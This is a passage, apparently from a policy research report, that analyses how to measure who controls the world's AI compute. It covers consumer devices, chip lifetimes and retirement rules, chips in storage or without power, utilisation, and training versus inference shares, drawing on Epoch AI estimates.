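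The other fear is that one actor could train much better models than anyone else, or run far more copies of them. For training, the evidence on pools suggests giving consumer devices almost no weight. The case for counting them is stronger for running copies, because separate copies can work on separate tasks and exchange only a few sentences, so slow connections hardly matter. If their owners cooperated, 200 million gaming cards could run a very large number of small models. This is the best argument for including consumer devices in a total meant to measure strength, but it depends on an actor who can direct them. Without one, their capacity does little to limit a dominant company.

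How much AI work moves onto people's own devices will also matter. Some expect cheap chips in phones and PCs to take over much of the work of running models, but Deloitte expects most of it to stay in data centers.

### Companies that can reach devices they don't own

Apple, Google and Microsoft already have a way to direct phones and PCs, because they can send software to them overnight and most owners accept it without reading what it does. Consent may therefore be a smaller obstacle for these companies than it was for Folding@home, which needed each person to volunteer.

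Google and Microsoft have used this reach before. Since 2017 Google has trained the text prediction in its keyboard app partly on users' Android phones, while the phones are charging, idle and on Wi-Fi. Windows uses some customers' upload bandwidth to send updates to other PCs. The keyboard model is tiny compared with a chatbot, but Google is coordinating real training across consumer phones.

Crediting such companies with every device they can reach would change the ranking. Windows runs on 93.6% of the machines in the Steam survey, according to HardverFokusz.hu. If the same share of gaming cards worldwide are in Windows machines, Microsoft can reach about 14 million H100e of them. That would be 26% of a combined total of 55 million, even without the chips in Microsoft's data centers. Microsoft would become the largest holder in the world, whereas its share falls if the devices are credited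 to their owners.

That surely overstates Microsoft's power. If an update made millions of gaming PCs run at full speed, owners would notice the fan noise and higher electricity bills within a day, and they could disconnect. Such an update would also be illegal in many countries. The devices have little memory and slow connections, so Microsoft could run small models on them but could hardly train a large one. It could therefore use them only briefly or lightly. It might get away with running a small amount of work on each device for a long time, and even 1% of 14 million H100e is 140,000.

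This argument is strongest for cars. A parked electric car has a large battery and usually a cooling system, and running a 100-watt computer for 20 hours would use about 2 kilowatt-hours, roughly 3% of a 60-kilowatt-hour battery. The carmaker also controls the software much more closely than a PC maker does. Tesla has delivered about 8 million cars since 2019, when it began fitting the computer that performs 144 trillion operations per second. Even if none had the faster later version, they would total 580,000 H100e, nearly as much as xAI's compute, which Epoch AI puts at 3% of the world total. Elon Musk, who controls both companies, has talked about using parked Teslas to run AI models. If he used the whole fleet, his share would rise from about 3% to nearly 6%.

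A sensible rule is to credit a consumer device to a company in proportion to the time the company runs its own work on it, and otherwise to leave the device out. Phones that train Google's keyboard for a few minutes a night would add almost nothing to Google's share, while a fleet of cars that a carmaker rented out for AI work every night would count substantially. The rule would also include gaming cards installed in server racks, which a list based on product names would miss. A million RTX 5090s, Nvidia's fastest gaming card, would come to about 420,000 H100e, or 2% of the end-2025 total. If one company had them in its racks, they could work together on a single job and should count like any other accelerator.

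## When does an old chip leave the total?

Chips shouldn't stay in the total forever, because some fail and owners replace the rest. Epoch AI's figure of 20 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025 is cumulative sales, so it includes every chip sold since the data begin, whether or not it still works. The working stock is smaller by an unknown amount. At recent growth rates, chips too old to use can account for only a few percent of the total, because about two-thirds of the capacity was less than a year old. If growth slowed, the choice of when to remove a chip could decide who has a majority.

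### How long chips last

Epoch AI assumes a data-center chip probably lasts three to six years, but doesn't subtract retired or broken chips from its sales data. In an older estimate that covered only Nvidia, Epoch AI did subtract them. It assumed an average life of five years, with about two-thirds of chips lasting between 3.5 and 6.5 years.

The five-year figure is a midpoint between two measured failure rates. Researchers followed 18,688 GPUs in Titan, an American supercomputer, for six years and found an average of 2.9 years between failures for each GPU. Meta had 268 GPU-related failures in 54 days while training its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s. That is one failure per GPU about every 3,300 days (16,384 × 54 / 268), or nine years. Both figures probably understate how long chips last, because a GPU that fails can often be used again.

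Company accounts contain another kind of estimate, because depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over the years its owner expects to use it. According to Slashdot's *The Accounting Uproar Over How Fast an AI Chip Depreciates* (2025), Alphabet and Microsoft use six years, up from three in 2020. Amazon had also moved to six by 2024 but went back to five for some equipment in 2025. Meta lengthened its period that year, which reduced its depreciation expense by $2.3 billion over nine months.

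Longer depreciation periods raise current profits, and the investor Michael Burry has called lengthening them a common form of fraud. National Law Review reports his view that GPUs have an economic life of two to three years, and that using this figure could cut the big cloud providers' reported earnings by more than $176 billion in total over the next few years. Fortune (2025) cites a critic who puts it at one or two years, now that Nvidia releases new chips annually. Nvidia replied that its customers' four-to-six-year periods reflect how long they have used their GPUs. In March 2026, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Was Michael Burry Right About AI Stocks for the Wrong Reason?* contrasted Burry's position with that of CoreWeave, whose business depends on older GPUs keeping their value.

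Most of this dispute is about money. Darden's *The AI Chip Depreciation Debate* is a business school teaching case about whether a chip that works for a decade can become economically obsolete in two years. If it can, Burry could be right about profits while the chips keep running, because a write-down reduces a company's earnings but not its operations per second.

Prices and usage are better evidence for a count of compute. Epoch AI found that A100s and H100s sold for roughly half their original price two years after release, so buyers still expected substantial use from them. Epoch AI assumes that half of CoreWeave's 2022 GPUs were gone a year later, but that the company will retire none in 2026 because customers still want older models. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long contracts, and Epoch AI points out that these keep the same chips in its fleet for several years.

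### Why age matters little while growth is fast

If the total grows by a factor g every year and nothing leaves it, then L years ago it was T / g^L. The chips that existed then are the ones that are more than L years old now, so their share of today's total is

share older than L years = g^(−L)

| Growth per year (g) | Over 1 year old | Over 2 years | Over 3 years | Over 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
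| 3.3-fold | 30% | 9% | 3% | 1% |
| 2.5-fold | 40% | 16% | 6% | 3% |
| 1.5-fold | 67% | 44% | 30% | 20% |

The real figures are close to those in the top row. In Epoch AI's sales data, chip sales were about 0.28 million H100-equivalents in 2022, 1.3 million in 2023 and 5.3 million in 2024. So at the end of 2025, about 34% of the 20 million was over a year old, 8% over two years old and 1.4% over three.

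Old chips' share of the total shrinks long before they stop working. In the older Nvidia estimate, the A100's generation made up 87% of the company's working capacity at the end of 2022 and 21% two years later, even though that generation's capacity had grown slightly.

Counting chips instead of operations would give old fleets more weight. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the number of chips in leading machines and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. At those rates, chips over three years old are 24% of all chips but 6% of the capacity. Measuring capacity in 4-bit operations would shrink the old chips' share further.

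The age formula leaves out chips that fail young. If a fraction f of working chips fails each year, and no failure is ever repaired, the failed share of everything sold is

f / (f + ln g)

With 3.3-fold growth, this is 8% or 9% at Meta's recorded failure rate and 22% at Titan's. The true figure must be well below these, since many failures are temporary. Unless one owner's chips are much less reliable than others', failures also have little effect on shares, because they shrink everyone's fleet in roughly the same proportion.

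### How fast the total is growing

Epoch AI estimates that computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% range from 2.7 to 4.1. In October 2026, it reported that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Both figures come from trends in quarterly sales. They differ because the first includes 2023, when sales grew roughly sixfold and Nvidia was shipping its first large volumes of H100s.

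Growth in sales also differs from growth in the stock. Epoch AI calculates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, while the capacity installed that year was 2.7 times that installed in 2024. After a surge, the stock keeps growing faster than sales for a while, because there are so few older chips compared with new ones. If sales then grow at a steady rate, the stock's growth gradually approaches that rate. The most recent figure for the stock's growth, from Epoch AI in November 2026, is 2.6-fold in a year.

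There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant. They may reflect a lull between generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July.

Age would start to matter even if sales only stopped growing. If the total grows 2.6-fold in 2026, it will reach about 52 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, including 32 million added that year. If annual sales then stayed at 32 million, the total would be 148 million at the end of 2029, and 35% of it would be over three years old.

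### Two buyers with equal purchases

To see what an age limit could do, suppose the total is 10 million H100-equivalents and has been growing by a factor of 1.5 a year. Two companies have each bought 4 million. The early buyer got 1 million of them more than five years ago, 1.2 million three to five years ago and 1.8 million in the past three years. The late buyer got 3.9 million in the past three years and 100,000 before that.

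| Rule | World total left (million H100e) | Early buyer | Late buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No age limit | 10.0 | 40% | 40% |
| Remove chips over 5 years old | 8.7 | 35% | 46% |
| Remove chips over 3 years old | 7.0 | 26% | 55% |

Under the three-year limit, the late buyer has a majority even though it has bought no more than the early buyer. This could not happen with 3.3-fold growth, because only 280,000 of the 10 million would be over three years old. Even if the early buyer owned all of them, removing them would leave it with 38% and the late buyer with 41%.

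When a fraction x of the total is too old to count, the removal formula implies that an actor can lose its majority only if its share was below 0.5 + 0.5x. This threshold assumes the actor owns all the old chips. With a three-year age limit, the threshold is 51.4% if the total grows 3.3-fold a year and 64.8% if it grows 1.5-fold a year. The United States has 72%, so it would keep its majority in both cases.

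### Which fleets are old

Public laboratories tend to buy a large machine all at once, so its chips are all about the same age. El Capitan, at a US national laboratory, has about 44,500 AMD chips, most of which arrived in mid-2024. They amount to about 44,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.2% of the end-2025 total, and a five-year limit would remove nearly all of them in 2029. University clusters are probably similar, because few universities can afford yearly upgrades.

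Older chips make up a larger share of China's compute than of the world's. Epoch AI thinks Chinese customers bought 10% to 20% of Nvidia's A100s before US export controls began in 2022. They then bought A800s and H800s until the US banned their export to China in October 2023. Together these chips amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents, or 16% of what Chinese companies officially owned at the end of 2025. Worldwide, 8% of capacity was that old.

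The table below removes old chips from the end-2025 baseline and leaves smuggled chips out of China's figure. It assumes that Google bought 8% of the chips Nvidia sold outside China before 2025.

| Chips removed | World total left (million H100e) | Google | Chinese owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 25% | 5.5% |
| Over 3 years old | 19.7 | 25% | 5.4% |
| Over 2 years old | 18.4 | 25% | 5.0% |
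| Over 1 year old | 13.1 | 28% | 4.6% |

Even Burry's shorter figure of two years would hardly change either share. The five hyperscalers' combined share would rise from 71% to about 72%. Only a one-year limit would noticeably change Google's share, and that limit is too short, since H100s bought in 2024 were still useful at the end of 2025.

### What the starting date leaves out

Epoch AI's sales data begin in 2022 for Nvidia and later for the other designers. A fixed starting date works like an age limit that rises by a year every year. At the end of 2025 it excluded Nvidia chips more than four years old, and at the end of 2026 it excludes those more than five years old.

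The older Nvidia estimate puts the missing stock of the company's chips at the end of 2021 at about 3.3 × 10²⁰ 16-bit operations per second, or 330,000 H100-equivalents. That is 1.7% of the end-2025 total, and it may be too high, because the estimate's figure for A100 capacity in 2022 is more than twice the figure in the newer sales data. Even if none of those chips were in the United States, adding them to the mid-2026 total would lower the US share only from 72% to about 71%.

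No comparable figure exists for early TPUs. If Google had owned as much TPU capacity by then as all of Nvidia's customers had in GPUs, which is unlikely, counting both would raise Google's share to less than 26%. The designers whose data start in 2024 made less than 10% of AI chips at that time, and Epoch AI believes they made even less before. Their missing chips would therefore add less than 1% to the total.

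### Three rules for removing a chip

A fixed age limit is the easiest rule to apply because it needs only sales records. But it removes working chips from the total along with broken ones. A company close to a legal limit on its share could keep running its old chips without counting them. This would matter a great deal if 30% of the world's capacity were over three years old. The rule would also understate the compute of countries that have to keep old chips because they can't legally buy new ones.

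An economic rule would remove a chip when it costs more to run than its output is worth. Epoch AI assumed that an H100 rents for $2 an hour in a check on CoreWeave's revenue, and it estimated that each one draws about 1.47 kilowatts, including its share of the server and other equipment. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs 15 cents an hour. If rents fell by 30% a year, as GPU prices have, an H100's rent would cover its electricity for about seven more years. If its other running costs were twice the cost of electricity, it would be worth running for about four years.

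Where electricity is scarce, an owner might also retire an old chip to free up power for a better one. But on the same assumptions, replacing an H100 with a B300 wouldn't raise revenue, because an H100 earns $1.36 an hour per kilowatt and a B300, at $3 an hour, earns $1.33. This fits the assumption that CoreWeave will retire nothing in 2026.

The trouble with an economic rule is that the total would change with prices. A rise in electricity prices could take thousands of chips out of the count, and a rise in demand for AI could bring them back. The rule could also exclude chips that governments and companies run at a loss to gain power, and a test of concentrated power should count those chips.

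The third rule keeps a chip in the total until its owner scraps it. This comes closest to measuring what an actor could use, and it correctly moves a resold chip to the buyer's share. Epoch AI used the age formula to estimate the largest share that second-hand chips could make up. If owners sold their GPUs after three years and capacity grew 2.3-fold a year, that share would be at most a twelfth of the total. The rule's weakness is that scrapping is hard to verify. A company near a limit would gain by reporting working chips as scrapped, so a regulator would need proof of destruction.

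Of the three options, removing chips when they are scrapped is best for a test of power. Cumulative sales are a good substitute only while the total is growing fast. Once the total grows less than about 1.6-fold a year, more than a tenth of it is over five years old, and a regulator would need records of which chips still exist.

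## Do chips in storage, without power or sitting idle count?

A new chip enters the cumulative sales figures weeks or months before it is used. Someone has to build it into a server, ship it, connect it to power and cooling, and assign it a workload. Epoch AI's total of 20 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025 therefore includes some chips that were not yet in use. When sales are growing quickly, chips waiting to be used can easily outnumber those that have worn out.

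### From the factory to the first job

| Stage | What has happened | Data that count the chip from here |
|---|---|---|
| Made | The factory has finished the chip | Epoch AI's study of chip components |
| Sold | The designer has booked the revenue | Epoch AI's sales data, and its ownership data for most companies |
| Delivered | The chip has reached its destination country | Customs records, and so Epoch AI's imports data |
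| Installed and powered | The server works | Epoch AI's list of large sites and its figure for xAI; CoreWeave's filings |
| Rented or assigned | A customer or an internal team can use it | Epoch AI's data on chip users |
| Running | It is doing calculations | The operators' own logs |

Chips can count as sold before they are installed. Nvidia books revenue when it delivers hardware, often to a company that assembles servers rather than the one that will run them. Epoch AI doesn't adjust for the time taken by assembly and the second delivery, or for the further weeks or months of installation. In its component study, Epoch AI counts chips even earlier, adjusting sales for changes in Nvidia's and AMD's inventories to include chips that exist but haven't yet brought in revenue.

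Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) credits chips to the developers that use them. It estimates how much capacity five leading developers have, not how heavily they use it. Company statements can also be vague about whether chips are running yet. Amazon's announcement that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed" could mean that they had arrived or that they were running.

### How much a delay leaves out

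By the formula used for old chips, the share of cumulative sales more than L years old is g^(−L), where g is the yearly growth factor. If each chip takes L years to go from sale to start-up, only those chips are running, so

share not yet running = 1 − g^(−L)

| Delay from sale to start-up | 3-fold growth (2025) | 2.6-fold growth (latest) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | 10% | 9% |
| 3 months | 24% | 21% |
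| 6 months | 42% | 38% |

If all owners take equally long to start up their chips, the total is smaller but their shares don't change, as long as all the fleets are growing at about the same rate. An owner that takes longer than the others has a smaller share. If Google took three months to start up its chips in 2025 and everyone else took five weeks, its share would fall from 25% of chips sold to about 22% of chips running.

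CoreWeave is the best-documented case because it publishes its operating power capacity, which rose from 360 megawatts at the end of 2024 to 850 a year later. From that capacity, Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave had deployed 781,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that CoreWeave owned 852,000, so about 8% were not yet deployed.

Epoch AI, however, inferred the number of waiting chips from CoreWeave's spending plans and an assumed delay, not from a count. It shortened that delay from three months in early 2025 to about five weeks by the end of the year. The longer figure matches what CoreWeave told investors at the time. In support of the shorter one, Epoch AI notes that GPUs costing over $30,000 each are expensive to leave in a warehouse, and that CoreWeave's managers said they had deployed more than 50,000 Blackwells within weeks of getting access to a data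 center. If the delay had still been three months in December, the waiting stock would have been about two and a half times as large, or 19% of everything CoreWeave owned.

The figure for xAI has the opposite bias. Epoch AI bases it mainly on when the company's two large Memphis data centers started up, which gives about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. This leaves out most chips that xAI had bought but not switched on, whereas Epoch AI counts Microsoft's and Google's chips from the moment of sale. Assuming a three-month delay between buying chips and switching them on, and an average growth rate, xAI would have owned about 720,000 H100-equivalents, a share of 3.6% instead of a little under 3%.

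Epoch AI's ownership figures leave out Nvidia's own inventory. At the end of 2025 the company had $21 billion of it, about 30% of a recent quarter's sales. At the B300's selling price, that would be nearly 500,000 chips, or 1.2 million H100-equivalents. But companies normally value inventory at cost, and it includes parts and half-built systems. At a production cost of around $6,000 per chip, $21 billion would be 3.5 million chips, more than all the Blackwells Nvidia had shipped outside China by October, so much of the inventory can't have been finished chips. Adding 1.2 million H100-equivalents to the total would lower Google's share from 25% to 23.6%. There is little reason to count chips Nvidia hasn't sold, since no AI developer can use them yet.

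### Chips waiting for electricity

The delays above are for chips whose data center is ready. In 2024 and 2025 data centers often weren't ready, and *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls power the most common limit on AI companies' growth in those years. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast around the start of November 2025 that a company without enough powered buildings may have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", though he didn't say how many, according to Techzine's *Satya Nadella*.

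In January 2026, TSMC's chief executive said the bottleneck was TSMC's own output, not electricity, and in February OpenAI's Sam Altman said it was chips again. CNAS expected chips to stay scarce until at least the end of 2026. It also said unpowered stockpiles might stay small because a company that expects a power shortage will order fewer chips.

Amazon's storage of Nvidia racks undermines the argument that idle GPUs are too expensive for anyone to hold. In October 2026 Business Insider published details of internal Amazon emails about a new procedure called Early Rack Receipt. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) describes how Amazon now takes ownership of racks before their final site is ready and keeps them in intermediate warehouses, because some of its US data centers lack the power to turn them on. Amazon expected about $5 billion worth of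 GB300 racks in August and about $3 billion worth a month after that. According to 龙's *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”*, a Chinese account of the same emails, Amazon wanted to secure the hardware before competitors could.

An Amazon spokesperson called storing racks near their sites normal practice. *Amazon lagert Nvidia-Racks zwischen, was bremst die Rechenzentren?* (SecurityDog, 2026) reports that the spokesperson also denied that the company generally lacks a plan for installing them.

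These sums are small compared with the world total. The rack prices that Epoch AI collected imply $42,000 to $55,000 per GB300 chip. At $50,000, the $11 billion expected from August through October would buy 220,000 chips, or about 560,000 H100-equivalents. If the world's stock was still growing 2.6-fold a year, it was about 44 million H100-equivalents by then, so Amazon's three months of racks came to a little over 1% of it. Even if all of them were still in warehouses, leaving them out would reduce the US share only from 72% to 71.6%. An Amazon share of 11% would drop to just under 10%.

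The evidence on Microsoft is harder to interpret. According to ServerNews' *Баланс не сходится* (2026), the Guardian found from internal documents in August that Microsoft had deployed 2.2 million AI chips, half as many as experts had forecast. International Business Times' *Microsoft Is Significantly Behind Its Own Targets For AI Chip Deployment* (2026) cites sources who say the number had barely changed in a year. But Epoch AI's sales data and its 21% share for Microsoft imply that the company had bought about 1.5 million Hoppers and Blackwells by October 2025. If Microsoft had already deployed nearly 2.2 million chips by that summer, then either the count includes many older models or Epoch AI's share for Microsoft is too low. Capacity can also grow while the count stays flat, since a B300 has 2.5 times the capacity of the H100 it replaces.

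Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI industry who worked on the Guardian's investigation, makes a much stronger claim in *Where're All The AI Chips?* (2026). He argues that most of the GPUs Nvidia has sold are in storage and that buyers take years to install them. He calculates that Microsoft's chips come to about 2 gigawatts, and Bloomberg later reported the same amount of AI capacity, out of a total of 12 gigawatts. Zitron couldn't establish whether the 2.2 million included chips set aside for OpenAI.

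The broader case is based on electricity. Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, including cooling and other equipment. *The AI Industry Is Lying To You*, an earlier issue of Zitron's newsletter Where's Your Ed At, estimates that only about 3 gigawatts of data center capacity, measured at the servers, came online in 2025. It cites the property firm CBRE's figure of 2.5 gigawatts for the main US markets.

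CoreWeave's filings show that it grew by 490 megawatts in 2025, which would be a sixth of the world's growth if the 3-gigawatt estimate were right. Yet CoreWeave added only about 4% of the AI compute sold that year. The estimate is much more likely to be missing a lot of construction, particularly the sites that large companies build for themselves outside the established markets. Epoch AI's list of large data centers covers about 46% of world compute, which also leaves limited room for most chips to be still in boxes, though the list may include some unfinished capacity. Zitron is probably right that some buyers are months behind, but the evidence doesn't show that most of the world's chips are waiting to be installed.

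In late 2026, chips still seem to be short in some places and power in others. 龙 reports that renting a B200 cost $6.01 an hour in October, about 40% more than in January, and that Amazon expects demand to exceed its capacity in 2027 too. High rents don't show how many chips are in storage, because a shortage of chips and a shortage of power would both raise rents. In November, Anthony (2026), in *AI data centers delays push inference chips into existing sites*, described how SambaNova, a chip company, promotes its air-cooled racks as a way to avoid slow construction, since they fit into existing buildings.

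### Busy hours and useful operations

Once a chip has power, utilisation can mean either of two things. One is the fraction of hours in which the chip has a job. The other is the fraction of its peak speed that it reaches during those hours. The work done in a period is

work = peak speed × time × fraction of hours busy × fraction of peak reached

The two fractions can differ widely. In the earlier example of an H100 serving a 70-billion-parameter model to one user, the chip is busy every second but reaches only 0.3% of its peak. Nvidia's standard monitoring tool would show it as fully used, because the tool reports the share of time that any program is running.

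The best evidence on how many hours chips are busy again comes from CoreWeave. Epoch AI assumed that customers were paying for 80% of CoreWeave's GPU hours and calculated revenue of $4.93 billion for 2025, close to the actual $5.1 billion. The rents and chip numbers in that calculation are also estimates, so it supports the 80% figure only roughly. *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle* (Sherman, 2026) gives a much lower figure, but it is an opinion piece, and ordinary businesses that buy their own GPUs own a small part of the total.

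Training runs give the clearest figures for the fraction of peak speed that chips reach. In 2024, Meta reported 38% to 43% of the H100's 16-bit peak for Llama 3.1, which is only about 20% of the 8-bit peak on which the H100-equivalent is based. DeepSeek v3 reached about 17% of its chips' 8-bit peak, even though it used 8-bit numbers for most of its training. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek reported 2.66 million chip-hours for this, so each chip averaged about 340 trillion operations per second.

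Waste can also be measured in electricity. Cawley (2026), in *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed*, reports Nvidia's claim that in some data centers only 60% of the power goes to AI work, while failures and restarts use 10%. The 60% is a fraction of energy, so it can't be multiplied by the other fractions.

The total work done in a year also depends on when chips arrived. The world's stock tripled in 2025, from about 6.7 million H100-equivalents to 20 million, and averaged about 12 million over the year, assuming steady growth. That many H100s would do 7.6 × 10²⁹ operations in a year at full speed, or about 1.2 × 10²⁹ if they ran 80% of the time at 20% of peak speed. A company that switched on its first 2 million H100-equivalents on December 1 would have had 10% of the world's capacity at the end of the year, but could have done about 1.4% of the year's work.

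The amount of computing done is the right measure of who produced most of a year's AI output, but it is a poor guide to what someone could do next month.

### Chinese data centers with too little to do

In China in 2025, the problem was often the reverse of Amazon's: buildings had power and were full of chips, but few people wanted to rent them. MIT Technology Review wrote in March 2025, citing the Chinese outlets Jiazi Guangnian and 36Kr, that up to 80% of the country's newly built computing resources were unused. Local governments and inexperienced companies had put many of the new centers in remote regions, where land and electricity were cheap. These sites suited training, but demand was moving toward answering users' questions quickly, which they did less well. In July, Reuters' sources said that data centers were running at 20% to 30% of capacity and that the government planned a national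 network to sell the surplus.

If every chip in China were busy 25% of the time and every chip elsewhere 80%, China's 10% of capacity would account for only about 3.4% of the chip-hours used worldwide. This surely exaggerates the effect, because the reports were about new and badly placed centers, while China's leading AI companies were short enough of good chips to rent them abroad. The figures are also from 2025 and shouldn't be applied unchanged to late 2026. By May 2026, CNAS was describing China as severely short of chips. One province could still have a surplus if its idle chips are too slow, too scattered or too hard to program for the companies that need more.

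Idle Chinese chips should count in full in a test of China's power. They have electricity, and the government planned a network to bring customers to them. Counting only chips in use would make China look weaker as its spare capacity grew.

### When ownership and running capacity disagree

Let d be the fraction of an actor's chips that are installed and powered, and e the same fraction for everyone else. The earlier correction for chips' real speed works here too, with k = d/e, and gives an actor with share s of the chips owned this share of deployed capacity:

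s′ = ds / (ds + e(1 − s))

The table shows two separate imaginary worlds, each with 20 million H100-equivalents in all.

| | Owned (million) | Deployed (million) | Share owned | Share deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 11 | 8 | 55% | 48% |
| Company A's rivals | 9 | 8.5 | 45% | 52% |
| Company B | 9.4 | 9.2 | 47% | 51% |
| Company B's rivals | 10.6 | 8.8 | 53% | 49% |

Company A has bought chips faster than it can find power for them, and it has a majority only if the chips in its warehouse count. Company B owns less than half of the chips but has prepared its sites well, so it has most of the compute that can be used now.

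Actual majorities are harder to overturn. If rivals were running all their chips, an actor would lose its majority to a five-week delay only if it owned less than about 53% of the chips. The five hyperscalers own 71%, and they would keep 65% of deployed capacity even if everything they bought in the last quarter of 2025 was still in boxes and everyone else's chips were running. Zitron's claim comes closer to overturning a majority. If 60% of the chips in the United States were unpowered and every chip abroad was running, the American share would fall from 72% to just under 51%.

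### What a stored chip is worth

One argument for counting stored chips is that their owner can switch them on later, sometimes within weeks. An owner short of electricity doesn't have to wait for more, because the stored chips can replace older ones. By the figures Epoch AI uses for CoreWeave, each kilowatt supplied to the servers can run H100s worth 0.68 H100-equivalents or B300s worth 1.12. Replacing H100s with stored B300s would therefore raise computing capacity by about 65% on the same electricity, if the building could cool them. At the rental prices used earlier, the swap wouldn't raise revenue, but an owner who cared more about gaining power than making money might do it anyway.

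While chips are scarce, a stored chip is one that a rival can't have. This is another argument for counting stored chips, but a count of deployed chips already reflects this effect. Suppose a company runs 45 chips and its rivals run 55, so it has 45% of deployed capacity. If it had bought ten of the rivals' chips before they could and left them in boxes, each side would be running 45 and its share would be 50%. Counting the boxed chips too would raise its share to 55%, as if it could use them today.

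A company can't use its chips without electricity. *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Microsoft gave its own Copilot products chips ahead of its cloud customers in 2026, and only a company with working chips has that kind of control over others. Stored chips also quickly become a smaller share of the world's stock. If that stock grows 2.6-fold a year, a stockpile that makes up 5% of it will make up less than 2% after a year in storage. How much a stored chip adds to its owner's control over others depends mostly on when it will get electricity, which sales records don't show.

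Deployed capacity is therefore the better main figure for power today, with stored chips reported beside it along with the date each batch is expected to have electricity. Sales data are an acceptable substitute for actors whose share is well away from 50%. If a chip were removed from the total whenever its owner turned it off, a company with 51% could reduce its share to half by switching off 4% of its chips on the day of the count. The scrapping rule for old chips prevents this, because a chip that has once run stays in the total while it is switched off.

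## Should the total cover all AI work, or only training and frontier development?

A count of AI chips includes every chip, whatever its use, from training the next Gemini model to choosing which videos people see on Instagram. Someone worried about who builds the most capable AI may consider the Instagram chips irrelevant. Leaving out such work changes companies' shares a great deal. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 11% of the world's deployed AI compute, but 28% of what the five largest American developers used combined.

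### What each job needs from a chip

Running a model, or inference, takes two operations per weight for each token. Training does the same two operations, then about four more to work backwards through the model and find how each weight should change, so it takes roughly three times as much computation per token. Training chips also need fast connections to one another, whereas inference can run on small, separate groups of chips in many places.

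Much of a developer's training never leads directly to a product. Before the final run, which produces the released model, researchers train smaller models to test ideas and do trial runs to catch problems.

Most data-center accelerators, including Nvidia's main GPUs and Google's TPUs, can do all of this work. A few chips suit one job much better than the others, such as the H20 for inference and Meta's MTIA for ranking posts and ads. Even among general-purpose chips, a newer model's advantage depends on the job. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated that Nvidia's Blackwells had a 1.5-fold advantage over H200s in training clusters, were about equal to them for many inference jobs, and had up to a fivefold advantage for the inference jobs that suit Blackwells best. A total for training alone would therefore need different conversion rates from a total for inference.

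### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

Generating attempts at a problem during reinforcement learning is inference, but its purpose is training. It used four-fifths of the compute in the INTELLECT-2 run, so counting only the model updates as training compute would have left that share out.

The chips that generate these attempts could also be answering customers' queries, and an outside observer would struggle to tell which they were doing. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* warns that if labs use more inference during training, policymakers may know less about what the best models can do. It also expects legal thresholds based on training compute to become less useful as more of a model's performance comes from inference.

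AI systems that do research cause the same difficulty. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that more compute means more AI researchers and more experiments running in parallel. Running an AI researcher is inference, but the result is a better model. It makes more sense to divide compute by purpose, separating research and development (R&D) from serving customers. R&D then includes final training runs, experiments, the attempts models make during reinforcement learning, and running any AI researchers.

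### How developers divide their compute

The best evidence is about OpenAI. According to press reports collected by Epoch AI, the company spent $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research in 2024. The research figure spreads a larger cost over several years, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's R&D compute cost about $5 billion that year. By that estimate, R&D took nearly three-quarters of the company's compute spending.

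By 2025, compute was split roughly evenly between R&D and serving users, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's spending is consistent with this. Its R&D compute was projected to cost about $9 billion, or 56% of the $16 billion it reportedly spent on cloud compute. R&D spending had almost doubled, but spending on serving a billion users had grown faster.

In March 2026 Epoch AI compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final training runs took a minority of R&D compute at all three. The median estimate for MiniMax, excluding its Hailuo video models, was 12%, with a 90% range from 6% to 24%, which Epoch AI considers similar to OpenAI's ratio. If OpenAI spends half its compute on R&D and 12% of that on final runs, those runs use only about 6% of its compute. A world total limited to final runs would therefore leave out nearly all the compute a developer uses, and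 a company's share would fall to zero between runs.

There is a theoretical reason to expect spending on training and inference to stay within the same range. A developer can often get the same performance from a longer training run or from letting the model do more work on each answer. Suppose that 1% more of either makes up for 1% less of the other. A company that spends $1 billion on training and $9 billion on inference could then spend $10 million more on training and save $90 million on inference. Such swaps would keep saving money until the two were equal. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* concludes that labs should spend comparable amounts on each if they can trade one for the other this flexibly. The argument is about training rather than experiments, so OpenAI's even split between R&D and inference supports it only loosely.

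### How much frontier developers use

A frontier developer is a company that works on the most capable models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated in May that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta probably had less than half of that world total.

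Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) followed in September with a median and a range for each of the five companies. The table compares these estimates with a deployed total of 16 million H100-equivalents, based on 20 million sold and an assumed three-month delay before they start running. The last column gives the share of the 20 million owned by the company or its parent.

| Developer | Million H100e used (90% range) | Share of deployed compute | Share of the five's compute | Share of chips owned |
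|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | 11% | 28% | close to 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | 10% | 26% | 25% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | 7% | 19% | close to 0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | 6% | 16% | 11.5% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | 4% | 10% | just under 3% |
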